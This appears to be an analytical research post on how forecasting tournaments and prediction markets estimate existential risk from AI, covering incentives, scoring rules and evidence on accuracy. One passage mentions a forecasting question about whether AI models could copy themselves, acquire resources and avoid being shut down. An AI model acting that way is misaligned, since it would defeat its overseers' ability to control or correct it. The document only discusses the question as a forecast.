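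Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the payments in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). For shorter-term questions, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For long-term questions about existential risk, they asked participants for their own forecast and for separate predictions of what superforecasters and experts would say. They rewarded accuracy on the two predictions but offered nothing for the participant's own forecast. Further bonuses went to people who both predicted others well and wrote persuasive explanations.

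The tournament's best-known results are the participants' own forecasts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

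Hadshar lists rewards for accuracy among the features that set these forecasts apart from expert surveys. That is true of the tournament as a whole, but by Karger's account, nobody was competing for money when they gave the 0.38% or the 3%. The survival weight therefore can't explain why superforecasters' long-term estimates are so low. Other rewards may have affected these estimates indirectly, by attracting people who enjoy forecasting or by making participants think harder about the arguments.

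The 2030 forecasts may be different, because Hadshar says reciprocal scoring applied only to later years. If the organisers score extinction by 2030 on the outcome, a forecaster loses nothing by reporting zero, because any reward would be worthless after extinction. Superforecasters' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 is 100 times their estimate of extinction by then, but for 2100 the ratio is less than six. That incentive would produce this pattern, but so would a belief that an AI able to kill everyone is much further off than one able to kill a tenth of humanity.

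Both groups also worked under the same rules, so the eightfold gap between their estimates of extinction by 2100 must come from differences between their members. Part of the gap comes from who was willing to spend months on the project. About 500 people applied, many through the organisers' professional networks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quotes its report as saying that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and doesn't claim that they represent their fields.

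Experts and superforecasters both put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which have a long historical record, at about 0.004%, so the experts weren't simply prone to exaggerate small probabilities. The two groups disagreed about risks with no such record, where they had to rely on arguments.

Some of those arguments were about when advanced AI would arrive, which experts expected by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that human-level AI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times the superforecasters' median.

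Participants also argued about what such an AI could and would do. Sceptics pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. They also expected people to regulate dangerous systems and keep them away from critical infrastructure. Worried participants thought people would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient, and that an AI trying to kill everyone might need to succeed only once.

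### Why few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion, with prizes for persuading others, barely changed either side's estimates. This result is harder to interpret because many participants dropped out. A commenter on the announcement notes that 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks dropout is a serious problem for measuring how much people updated, since those who left might have changed their minds, but he worries less about its effect on the overall estimates.

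Several participants blamed the format. One described a team of about a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames", hastily written notes, and waits of over a week for feedback. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent and others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation based on incentives. Ideal reasoners' forecasts would have moved closer together as they exchanged evidence. Real people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they run little risk of being embarrassed by the facts. In support, the paper reports that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and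 that they overestimated how high other people's long-term forecasts would be.

Delayed feedback could explain this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that forecasters differ in when they expect dangerous AI. Someone who expects it to arrive in the 2040s will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, however accountable they feel. Distant feedback should also let sceptics be overconfident, and an extreme forecast near zero is much harder to notice than one of 50%. The XPT had no comparison group that expected quicker feedback on the same questions, so it can't separate the effect of delay from the effect of people's beliefs about the future.

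### Does predicting others well show insight?

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This held within both groups. Hadshar compares the best fifth with everyone:

| By 2100 | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
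| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Being able to predict others' answers may be a sign of good judgment. A person who can say what their opponents believe has probably listened to them, and Hadshar mentions evidence that people who score well at this are also more accurate on short-term questions. If so, these figures are a reason to trust the lower estimates.

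However, the make-up of the group could produce the same result. People often guess what others think by starting from their own opinion. Suppose everyone in the tournament simply predicts that both groups' medians for AI extinction equal their own forecast. The true medians are 0.38% and 3%. A sceptic who believes 0.3% misses them by 0.08 and 2.7 percentage points, while a worried participant who believes 20% misses by about 20 and 17. The sum of squared errors is about 7 for the sceptic and 674 for the worried participant, although neither has shown any understanding of other people's views.

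Sceptics have a further advantage because probabilities can't go below zero. Someone who believes the probability is 0% misses the superforecasters' median by only 0.38 percentage points. The best predictors would then include nearly everyone with a very low estimate, so the best predictors' median could easily fall below the whole group's, as it does in the table. If both groups had given a median of 20%, the sceptics would have been among the worst predictors and the worried participants among the best.

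Hadshar gives another reason to suspect that the group's make-up affected the scores: superforecasters' higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they may just have known their colleagues well. The figures for the best AI experts are also uncertain, because that group has only five people.

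The organisers could learn more by scoring people only on how well they predict the group they disagree with, and by measuring errors as ratios, so that mistaking 0.4% for 0.04% counts as much as mistaking it for 4%. Until someone does this, the link is weak evidence for the lower estimates. A stronger test is whether people with low estimates predict more accurately on questions that have resolved. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's shorter-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

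### A longer argument between fewer people

The institute followed the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its 22 participants included people very worried about AI, who put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and sceptics, who put it at 0.1%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. The two groups still moved very little towards each other, so a lack of time or attention probably doesn't explain the XPT's result.

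The organisers then looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. The best question they found would close only about one point of the roughly 25-point gap on average. One candidate was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, the sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.091% if it didn't happen, a change too small to notice.

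Rewarding forecasters for short-term accuracy may not improve their long-term estimates. If neither side expects the next few years to prove it badly wrong, both can earn good scores and keep their views about 2100.

The two groups' estimates were closer on other questions. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. For the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of AI causing extinction or another listed disaster, such as a halving of the population with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group gave 40%. Much of the 250-fold disagreement about this century is therefore about when a catastrophe would happen. However, the long-term question also covers a wider set of outcomes, so some of the agreement may come from the broader definition.

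### LEAP's estimates

Most of LEAP's questions have factual answers, and the institute rewards forecasts for accuracy once those answers are known. For questions that facts can't settle, it asks forecasters to predict what LEAP's panelists will say at a later date and scores each prediction by its squared error.

In its May–June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of AI catastrophe both without a scenario and under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

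| Median expert forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one killed a tenth of humanity. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI, compared with about 30% of the risk if progress is slow.

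LEAP's experts are less worried about AI catastrophe than the XPT's AI experts were in 2022, with a median of 5% instead of 12% for 2100 and 2% instead of 5% for 2050. The definitions of catastrophe are nearly the same, and AI has become far more capable in the meantime. Living with the technology may have reassured some experts. But the two panels consist of different people, and the XPT's experts had unusually close ties to effective altruism, so the change of panel could explain the whole difference.

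### A share of panelists reported as a probability

A question in LEAP's first report, from 2025, shows how the need to reward an answer can change its meaning. The institute wanted to know how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030. People might still disagree in 2030 about which scenario had come true, which would leave no agreed outcome to score forecasts against. The survey therefore asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match. On average, experts predicted that 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress, and the institute reported this as experts giving rapid progress a 23% chance.

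A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that the share of experts who will say an outcome occurred is different from the probability of that outcome. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote isn't giving that candidate a 55% chance of winning. The post imagines asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so a forecaster who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not would answer 100%, and one who thinks it slightly less likely would answer 0%.

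Whether forecasters should answer like that depends on the scoring rule. Under absolute error, which penalizes the distance between forecast and result, the best answer is the median of the possible results, so the volcano example is correct. Under squared error, the best answer is their average, so a forecaster who sees a 51% chance that everyone says "yes" should answer 51%, which is also the probability of an eruption. LEAP's question would therefore have measured probability perfectly if panelists were certain to agree on the right scenario and respondents had worked out their best answer under squared error.

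Panelists probably won't all agree. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.16 |
| 23% | 0.104 | 0.18 |
| 36% | 0.087 | 0.25 |

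She believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%, but her best answer is 36% under squared error, which LEAP used, and 20% under absolute error. If she had answered 23% under squared error with the same expectations about the panel, she would have believed the chance was only about 4%.

Few respondents probably did this calculation. The scenario descriptions took up several pages, and some people may have given their own probability of rapid progress instead. If so, the original 23% was closer to a probability than the wording implied, but nobody can tell how many people answered that way.

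One of the LEAP report's authors defended the design in a reply to the post, saying that asking about the panel's later judgment allowed the institute to reward accuracy and relied on a crowd's tendency to be right more often than its members. A stubborn panelist who will call any future "rapid" can also still usefully predict what everyone else will say. The author added that most LEAP questions have ordinary factual answers.

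The post also criticized the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI completed about half of the day-long freelance programming jobs of 2025, so respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. That might have raised their expectations, as the choice between percentages and "1 in X" did in the institute's public survey. The author replied that "slow" was also meant to cover anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. He agreed that the report should say "best matching" when describing the results.

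By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the wording. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it no longer tells readers how likely experts think rapid progress is. The XPT had avoided this problem on its long-term questions by asking participants for both their own forecasts and predictions of other people's forecasts, and rewarding only the latter.

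## Whether stronger rewards make forecasts more accurate

The XPT and LEAP both pay forecasters for accuracy, on the assumption that people forecast better when they have something at stake. Researchers can test that assumption only on questions that have resolved. On those questions, scoring forecasters seems to improve accuracy a little. Using real money instead of play money has had no consistent effect. Choosing better forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts well have improved accuracy more clearly.

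### Why extra money should buy less and less

Neyman models an expert who must forecast whether a biased coin will land heads tomorrow and can flip it today as often as they like, at a fixed cost per flip. The organiser pays by a proper scoring rule, so the size of the reward affects only how many flips are worth making.

Suppose every bias is equally likely at the start. After n flips, the average squared gap between the expert's forecast and the coin's true chance of heads is 1/(6(n + 2)). If each flip costs c dollars' worth of effort and the organiser deducts k dollars times the Brier penalty, the expert wants to minimise:

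k / (6(n + 2)) + cn, which gives n = √(k / 6c) − 2

If each flip costs one cent and k = $6, the expert makes 8 flips and is typically wrong by about 13 percentage points. To halve that error, the organiser has to raise k sixteenfold, to $96, which makes 38 flips worthwhile. Neyman also shows that some proper rules leave a smaller error than others when the expert chooses the number of flips this way, so an organiser can gain some accuracy by changing the rule.

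The model assumes that more effort always brings more evidence. Forecasters can read more about human extinction, but they can't run repeated trials to estimate its probability.

### Paid and unpaid reports in experiments

The clearest evidence that scoring helps comes from the 2021 experiment by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, in which scoring lowered the median error by about 0.2 standard deviations. But all the questions resolved within a month, and the experiment didn't test whether prizes larger than $100 would have worked better.

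Laboratory results are more mixed. In Armantier and Treich's dice experiment, people paid a flat fee gave noisier answers than people paid for accuracy, but their answers were closer to the truth on average. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that explaining a proper scoring rule's payoffs can make reports less truthful. The proof that honest reports earn the most applies to people who correctly work out their best report, and someone who studies a payoff table may make a mistake. On an extinction question, a full explanation might also lead forecasters to notice that nobody will ever collect the penalty for reporting zero.

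### Play money and real money

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two betting sites on the same 208 American football games in autumn 2003. TradeSports used real money and NewsFutures used play money. The researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on game day, a few hours before kick-off.

The two sites were almost equally accurate. Favourites on TradeSports, which used real money, had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while those on NewsFutures, which used play money, had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8%. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human players. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th.

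Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information. But a rich trader on a real-money site may have inherited the money, whereas the only way to get rich on a play-money site is to forecast well, so play money may give better forecasters more influence. Servan-Schreiber had an interest in the result, as co-founder and chief executive of NewsFutures, the play-money site. NewsFutures let its richest players bid for real prizes worth a few hundred dollars, so its traders weren't playing purely for fun.

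A tie over 208 games is weak evidence that the forecasts were equally accurate. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) notes that most of the variation in Brier scores is luck, because small errors raise the expected score so little. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of winning and a forecaster's estimate is off by d. The error adds d² to the expected penalty, but the result of any one game moves the score by d in one direction or the other. The expected gap between this forecaster and one who says 50% therefore takes about 4/d² games to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for calling a difference real. That is about 400 games for an error of 10 percentage points.

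Prices on the two football sites differed by 3.4 points on average. If one site had been exactly right and the other off by 3.4 points in every game, researchers would have needed about 3,500 evenly matched games to show which was more accurate. The study can rule out a large benefit from real money, but not a small one, and only for football, where newspapers and bookmakers already publish most of what traders need to know.

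Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) found no significant difference between real-money and play-money forecasts of box-office takings, but it covered only 19 films. *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets* (Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy, 2010) used ipredict, a platform that offered both kinds of contract, and so avoided comparing two sites with different rules. Across all 44,169 trading observations, play money was slightly but not significantly more accurate. When the comparison was limited to contracts on the same events, real money was significantly more accurate. This same-event result is probably the best evidence in favour of real money, although traders chose which kind of contract to buy.

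The most recent comparison favours play money. Hypermind has run play-money markets since 2014, mostly on elections, geopolitics and economics, and shares a few thousand euros a year among its best traders. Its questions often take months or years to resolve. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average Brier penalty of 0.119 for Hypermind at the midpoint of each market, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi, which use real money, after adjusting their scores for the mix of topics.

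This is the platform's own report, and the three sites' questions were matched by topic but weren't the same, so one site's elections could easily have been closer than another's. Servan-Schreiber claims only that the scores are in the same range. In an opinion piece that Jewish World Review reprinted, he also says Hypermind beat two real-money exchanges, PredictIt and Betfair, in each of four cases, by an average of 16% and 17%, but four cases are far too few to separate skill from luck.

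### Markets and polls with the same forecasters

The Good Judgment Project, the research team that first identified superforecasters, ran the largest experiment on markets and polls. Over two seasons, more than 2,400 participants forecast 261 geopolitical events (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017, *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*). The project randomly assigned them either to a prediction market, which ranked them by earnings, or to a poll, which asked for probabilities and ranked them by Brier score. Some poll participants worked alone and others worked in teams, which had up to 15 members according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

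Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the combined forecast for systematic error. The team polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

Forecasters were assigned at random, so the market's loss wasn't due to attracting worse forecasters. The experiment still doesn't test the effect of rewards, because both groups were competing for a place in a ranking, and the polls that won also benefited from teamwork and a statistical model.

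Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, came closer to isolating the effect of the reward. They asked 535 traders in the project's market to estimate an event's probability each time they placed an order on it. The project ranked traders on a leaderboard but didn't score these estimates for any reward, and everyone who traded on at least 25 events received the same $250 gift card. The 113 questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

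Most participants seem to have answered seriously. In 84% of orders, the stated belief was consistent with the trade, in the sense that the trader didn't expect to lose money on it. How useful the answers were depended on how the researchers combined them:

| Forecast | Brier penalty (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Most recent fifth of beliefs only | 0.249 |
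| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremised | 0.210 |
| Average of market price and the final combined belief | 0.210 |

The best combination of beliefs scored about 7% better than the market (the paper's text gives 12%, which doesn't match its figures), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Averaging the combined beliefs with the market price gave a statistically significant improvement over the price alone. Simply asking traders for their beliefs therefore gave the researchers information that the trades hadn't fully revealed.

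The result doesn't show that people would forecast equally well without any reward. The participants had already thought about the question in order to trade on it, they could see the market price, and they were competing for a chance to become superforecasters. An AI researcher filling in a survey has none of these advantages.

The largest improvement in the table came from replacing a simple average with the full statistical method, which lowered the penalty by 0.073, more than four times the final gap between beliefs and prices. According to Dana and colleagues, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that even in American football, where betting markets are large, the markets had only a tiny edge over opinion polls across thousands of games.

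Extremising, the last step, can make small probabilities much smaller. It moves an average away from 50%, on the grounds that random error pulls individual answers towards the middle and each person knows only part of what the group knows. Dana and colleagues did it by squaring the odds, so that 70% becomes 84%. The same formula would turn the 5% median from the AI researchers' survey into 0.28%. That would be justified if the researchers had reached 5% from separate evidence, but if they are all relying on the same few arguments, squaring the odds counts those arguments twice. The project chose the formula because it had worked on an earlier year's geopolitical questions, and there is no similar set of extinction questions to test it on.

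### Training, teamwork and selection

People often credit rewards for improvements that had other causes. Tetlock's earlier studies of political experts found them persistently overconfident, while the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were well calibrated. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions, over three seasons of about nine months each, and found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

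The earlier experts had no reward for accuracy, but they also had no training, little practice and no prompt feedback, so the contrast doesn't show which of these mattered. The project experimented with training and teamwork. An hour of training on base rates, averages, simple models and common biases halved overconfidence over the following year. Training and teamwork together reduced it to 1 point. Moore and colleagues didn't vary the reward, so their results don't show what it contributed.

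Forecasts can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated near zero. The remaining overconfidence was greatest in the most confident forecasts. A 3-point gap hardly matters for a forecast of 60%, but with the same gap, events given a 1% chance would happen 4% of the time.

Choosing skilled forecasters may improve accuracy more than offering stronger rewards. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, cite research suggesting that the skill of the people in a crowd may affect its accuracy more than how an organiser elicits or combines their forecasts. Given enough resources, they recommend recruiting thousands of people, asking at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. A tournament that pays for accuracy and then invites back its winners will improve even if the money never changed anyone's forecast, so its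 organisers could easily credit the money for an improvement that came from selection.

### Elections and matched questions

Recent elections have been used to argue both for and against real-money markets. In the 2022 US midterms, every forecaster that didn't use money beat every real-money market, according to a chart in Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* reproduces results from the same analyst, who scored the sites on a logarithmic scale. FiveThirtyEight's statistical model beat Polymarket and PredictIt, but it also beat Manifold, which uses play money, so play money didn't guarantee success.

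Two years later, the real-money markets did better. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) used data from Kalshi and other sources to score forecasts of the same races. The forecasts covered the final month of the 2024 campaign, or the final six days for House districts. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, which makes it a rough test of smaller stakes.

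| Forecaster | National race | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.108 | – |

In the national column, accuracy rises with the size of the stake, but the column covers only one election outcome. Polymarket put Donald Trump's chances at about 60%, PredictIt at 53% and the models at about 50%, and he won. If he had lost, a steady forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for a steady forecast of 50%, and the table would have seemed to show that money makes forecasts worse.

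The Senate races offer more separate outcomes, and the gap between the markets and FiveThirtyEight almost disappears there. In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight's model was clearly more accurate. Kalshi's traders had staked only $236,000 on all 24 districts, and Crane and Strumpf think this was too little money to attract good forecasts, though they concede that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

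Crane and Strumpf's data on individual traders show more clearly how money can improve a price. On Kalshi, people who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their choice of side was unrelated to how their home area voted. On PredictIt in 2016, where a cap on stakes kept any trader from dominating, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36% on him. Crane and Strumpf conclude that prices are accurate when people trading for profit can stake enough to set them.

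That is plausible as a claim about who has the most influence, but it doesn't show that money made any individual trader less partisan, since people chose how much to trade. The two measures of partisanship also differ. A trader's home area is a much cruder guide to their politics than their party registration, so the measured link would be weaker even if Kalshi's traders were just as partisan.

Comparisons of whole platforms can produce the opposite ranking. *Prediction Markets?*, by Clinton and Huang, examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. PredictIt did best despite having the tightest limit on stakes, but the platforms listed different questions, and a platform that lists more close races will get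 more outcomes wrong.

Wasabipesto's *Calibration City* tries to compare Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus on the same questions. The plan was to have an AI model group markets by narrow question, such as who will win a particular election, and then to check that the markets in each group had essentially the same resolution terms. Each site's score depends on its accuracy relative to the others on the same question, with credit for being right early. Across 931 linked markets, Kalshi led by a few per cent, but no site was best on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket were good at sports, while Metaculus, which doesn't use money, was best on scientific topics. The sites differ in their users as well as their rewards, so readers can use the scores to choose which site to consult on a topic, but not to determine why that site does well.

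### How far the results reach

The outcomes of all these forecasts could be checked within hours, months or, for some of Hypermind's markets, a few years. The studies show that the best method depends on how long the wait is. Dana and colleagues found that stated beliefs beat market prices by 0.232 to 0.271 in the first half of a question's life and fell slightly behind in the second half. This supports the earlier argument that market prices are less accurate when traders have to lock up their money. However, that argument predicts poor calibration, and stated beliefs did better mainly because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

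For each extra month before resolution, the market's penalty rose by about 0.014 relative to that of stated beliefs. Extending this trend very far would be a mistake. By 2100, it would put the market about 12 points behind on a scale where the worst possible score is 2. The direction of the effect is some reason to prefer a careful combination of people's stated beliefs to a market price on a question about 2100, but it is not evidence that either will be accurate.

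Early forecasts from both methods also overestimated how much would happen. Events with market probabilities of 41% to 50% in the first half of a question's life happened only about a quarter of the time. Forecasters who overestimate change over three months might also overestimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the project's questions were about events like treaties and missile tests, which forecasters can compare with a long history of similar events.

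The comparisons are even less informative about very small probabilities. Suppose a reward makes people report 0.1% for events that really have a 1% chance. By the same calculation as for the football games, researchers would need about 2,000 resolved questions about independent events of this kind before the difference in Brier scores was likely to stand out from luck. That is more than the 1,141 markets of all kinds that Hypermind has resolved in 12 years.

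## Whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to the long term

Organisers who can't score forecasts of extinction could instead pay people for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, find out who is good at them, and trust those people on the questions that won't resolve in time. Readers already reason this way when they defer to superforecasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, treats the XPT's forecasts as "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes.

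Using short-term accuracy to judge long-term forecasts works only if the scores reflect skill more than luck, which takes a lot of questions. The skill of forecasting next year also has to help with events decades away, and it has to carry over between subjects, because few checkable questions resemble extinction. Forecasters have to put effort into the long-term questions even though they are rewarded only for the short-term ones. Finally, accurate forecasters have to give different long-term estimates from inaccurate ones. If both groups put the probability of human extinction from AI at 1%, knowing which group is more accurate doesn't change the estimate.

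### The XPT's first resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and biological and nuclear weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

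Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

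Neither rule helps estimate the risk of extinction from AI, since the first always gives 0% and the second needs a series of past extinctions to extend, which doesn't exist. A good score on these 38 questions may largely reflect a habit of expecting little to happen, which would be dangerous if AI turned out to be an exception.

On AI, expecting little to happen was a mistake. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

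| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster change than superforecasters did, so they were more accurate on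 AI and less accurate on climate, a difference that the groups' nearly equal overall scores don't show.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. People who gave low estimates of extinction risk weren't noticeably better at forecasting the near future than people who gave high ones.

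### What a correlation near zero can show

We would expect this result if skill on short-term questions were unrelated to skill at judging long-term risk. But we might also see it if the two were moderately related, because 38 questions are too few to measure anyone's skill well.

With 169 participants, luck alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also makes the observed correlation weaker than the true one. If lasting differences in skill account for only a quarter of the variation in scores, the observed correlation will be about half the true one (the square root of a quarter). A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.15, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.35, which the institute would almost certainly have noticed. On these assumptions, the result makes a strong link unlikely,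 but a modest one is still possible and could favour either the sceptics or the worried.

The tournament's members were also unusually alike, with few bad forecasters among them, which makes a link between skill and beliefs harder to see. Combining all the topics into one score could also hide a link. Scores on AI questions alone would be more useful for deciding whom to trust on AI extinction, but too few of those questions have resolved, and most of them measured the same thing, how fast language models improve.

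Giving more weight to the XPT participants who have been accurate so far would leave the estimates of long-term risk roughly unchanged. That could change when the next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that human-level AI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

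Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on long-range forecasting needs at least ten years to produce results. Tetlock already had some forecasts old enough to check. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

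The team's reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
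|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| New nuclear powers, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. Specialists in border disputes were no more accurate than anyone else, and accuracy on borders fell faster. One commentator, Treisman, suggested that expertise helps when events follow regular causes that outsiders don't already know. Acquiring a nuclear weapon takes a known set of means and motives, whereas borders change for too many different reasons. Human extinction caused by AI is hard to classify in this way. People can list the steps it would require, but there are no past cases from which experts could have learned which steps matter.

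The study is encouraging about long-range forecasting in general, but the samples were tiny and the team had picked questions that forecasters had some chance of answering well. It also provides no evidence about small probabilities. The forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything closer to 0% than to 10% down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero.

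In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which makes a closer comparison with AI catastrophe:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

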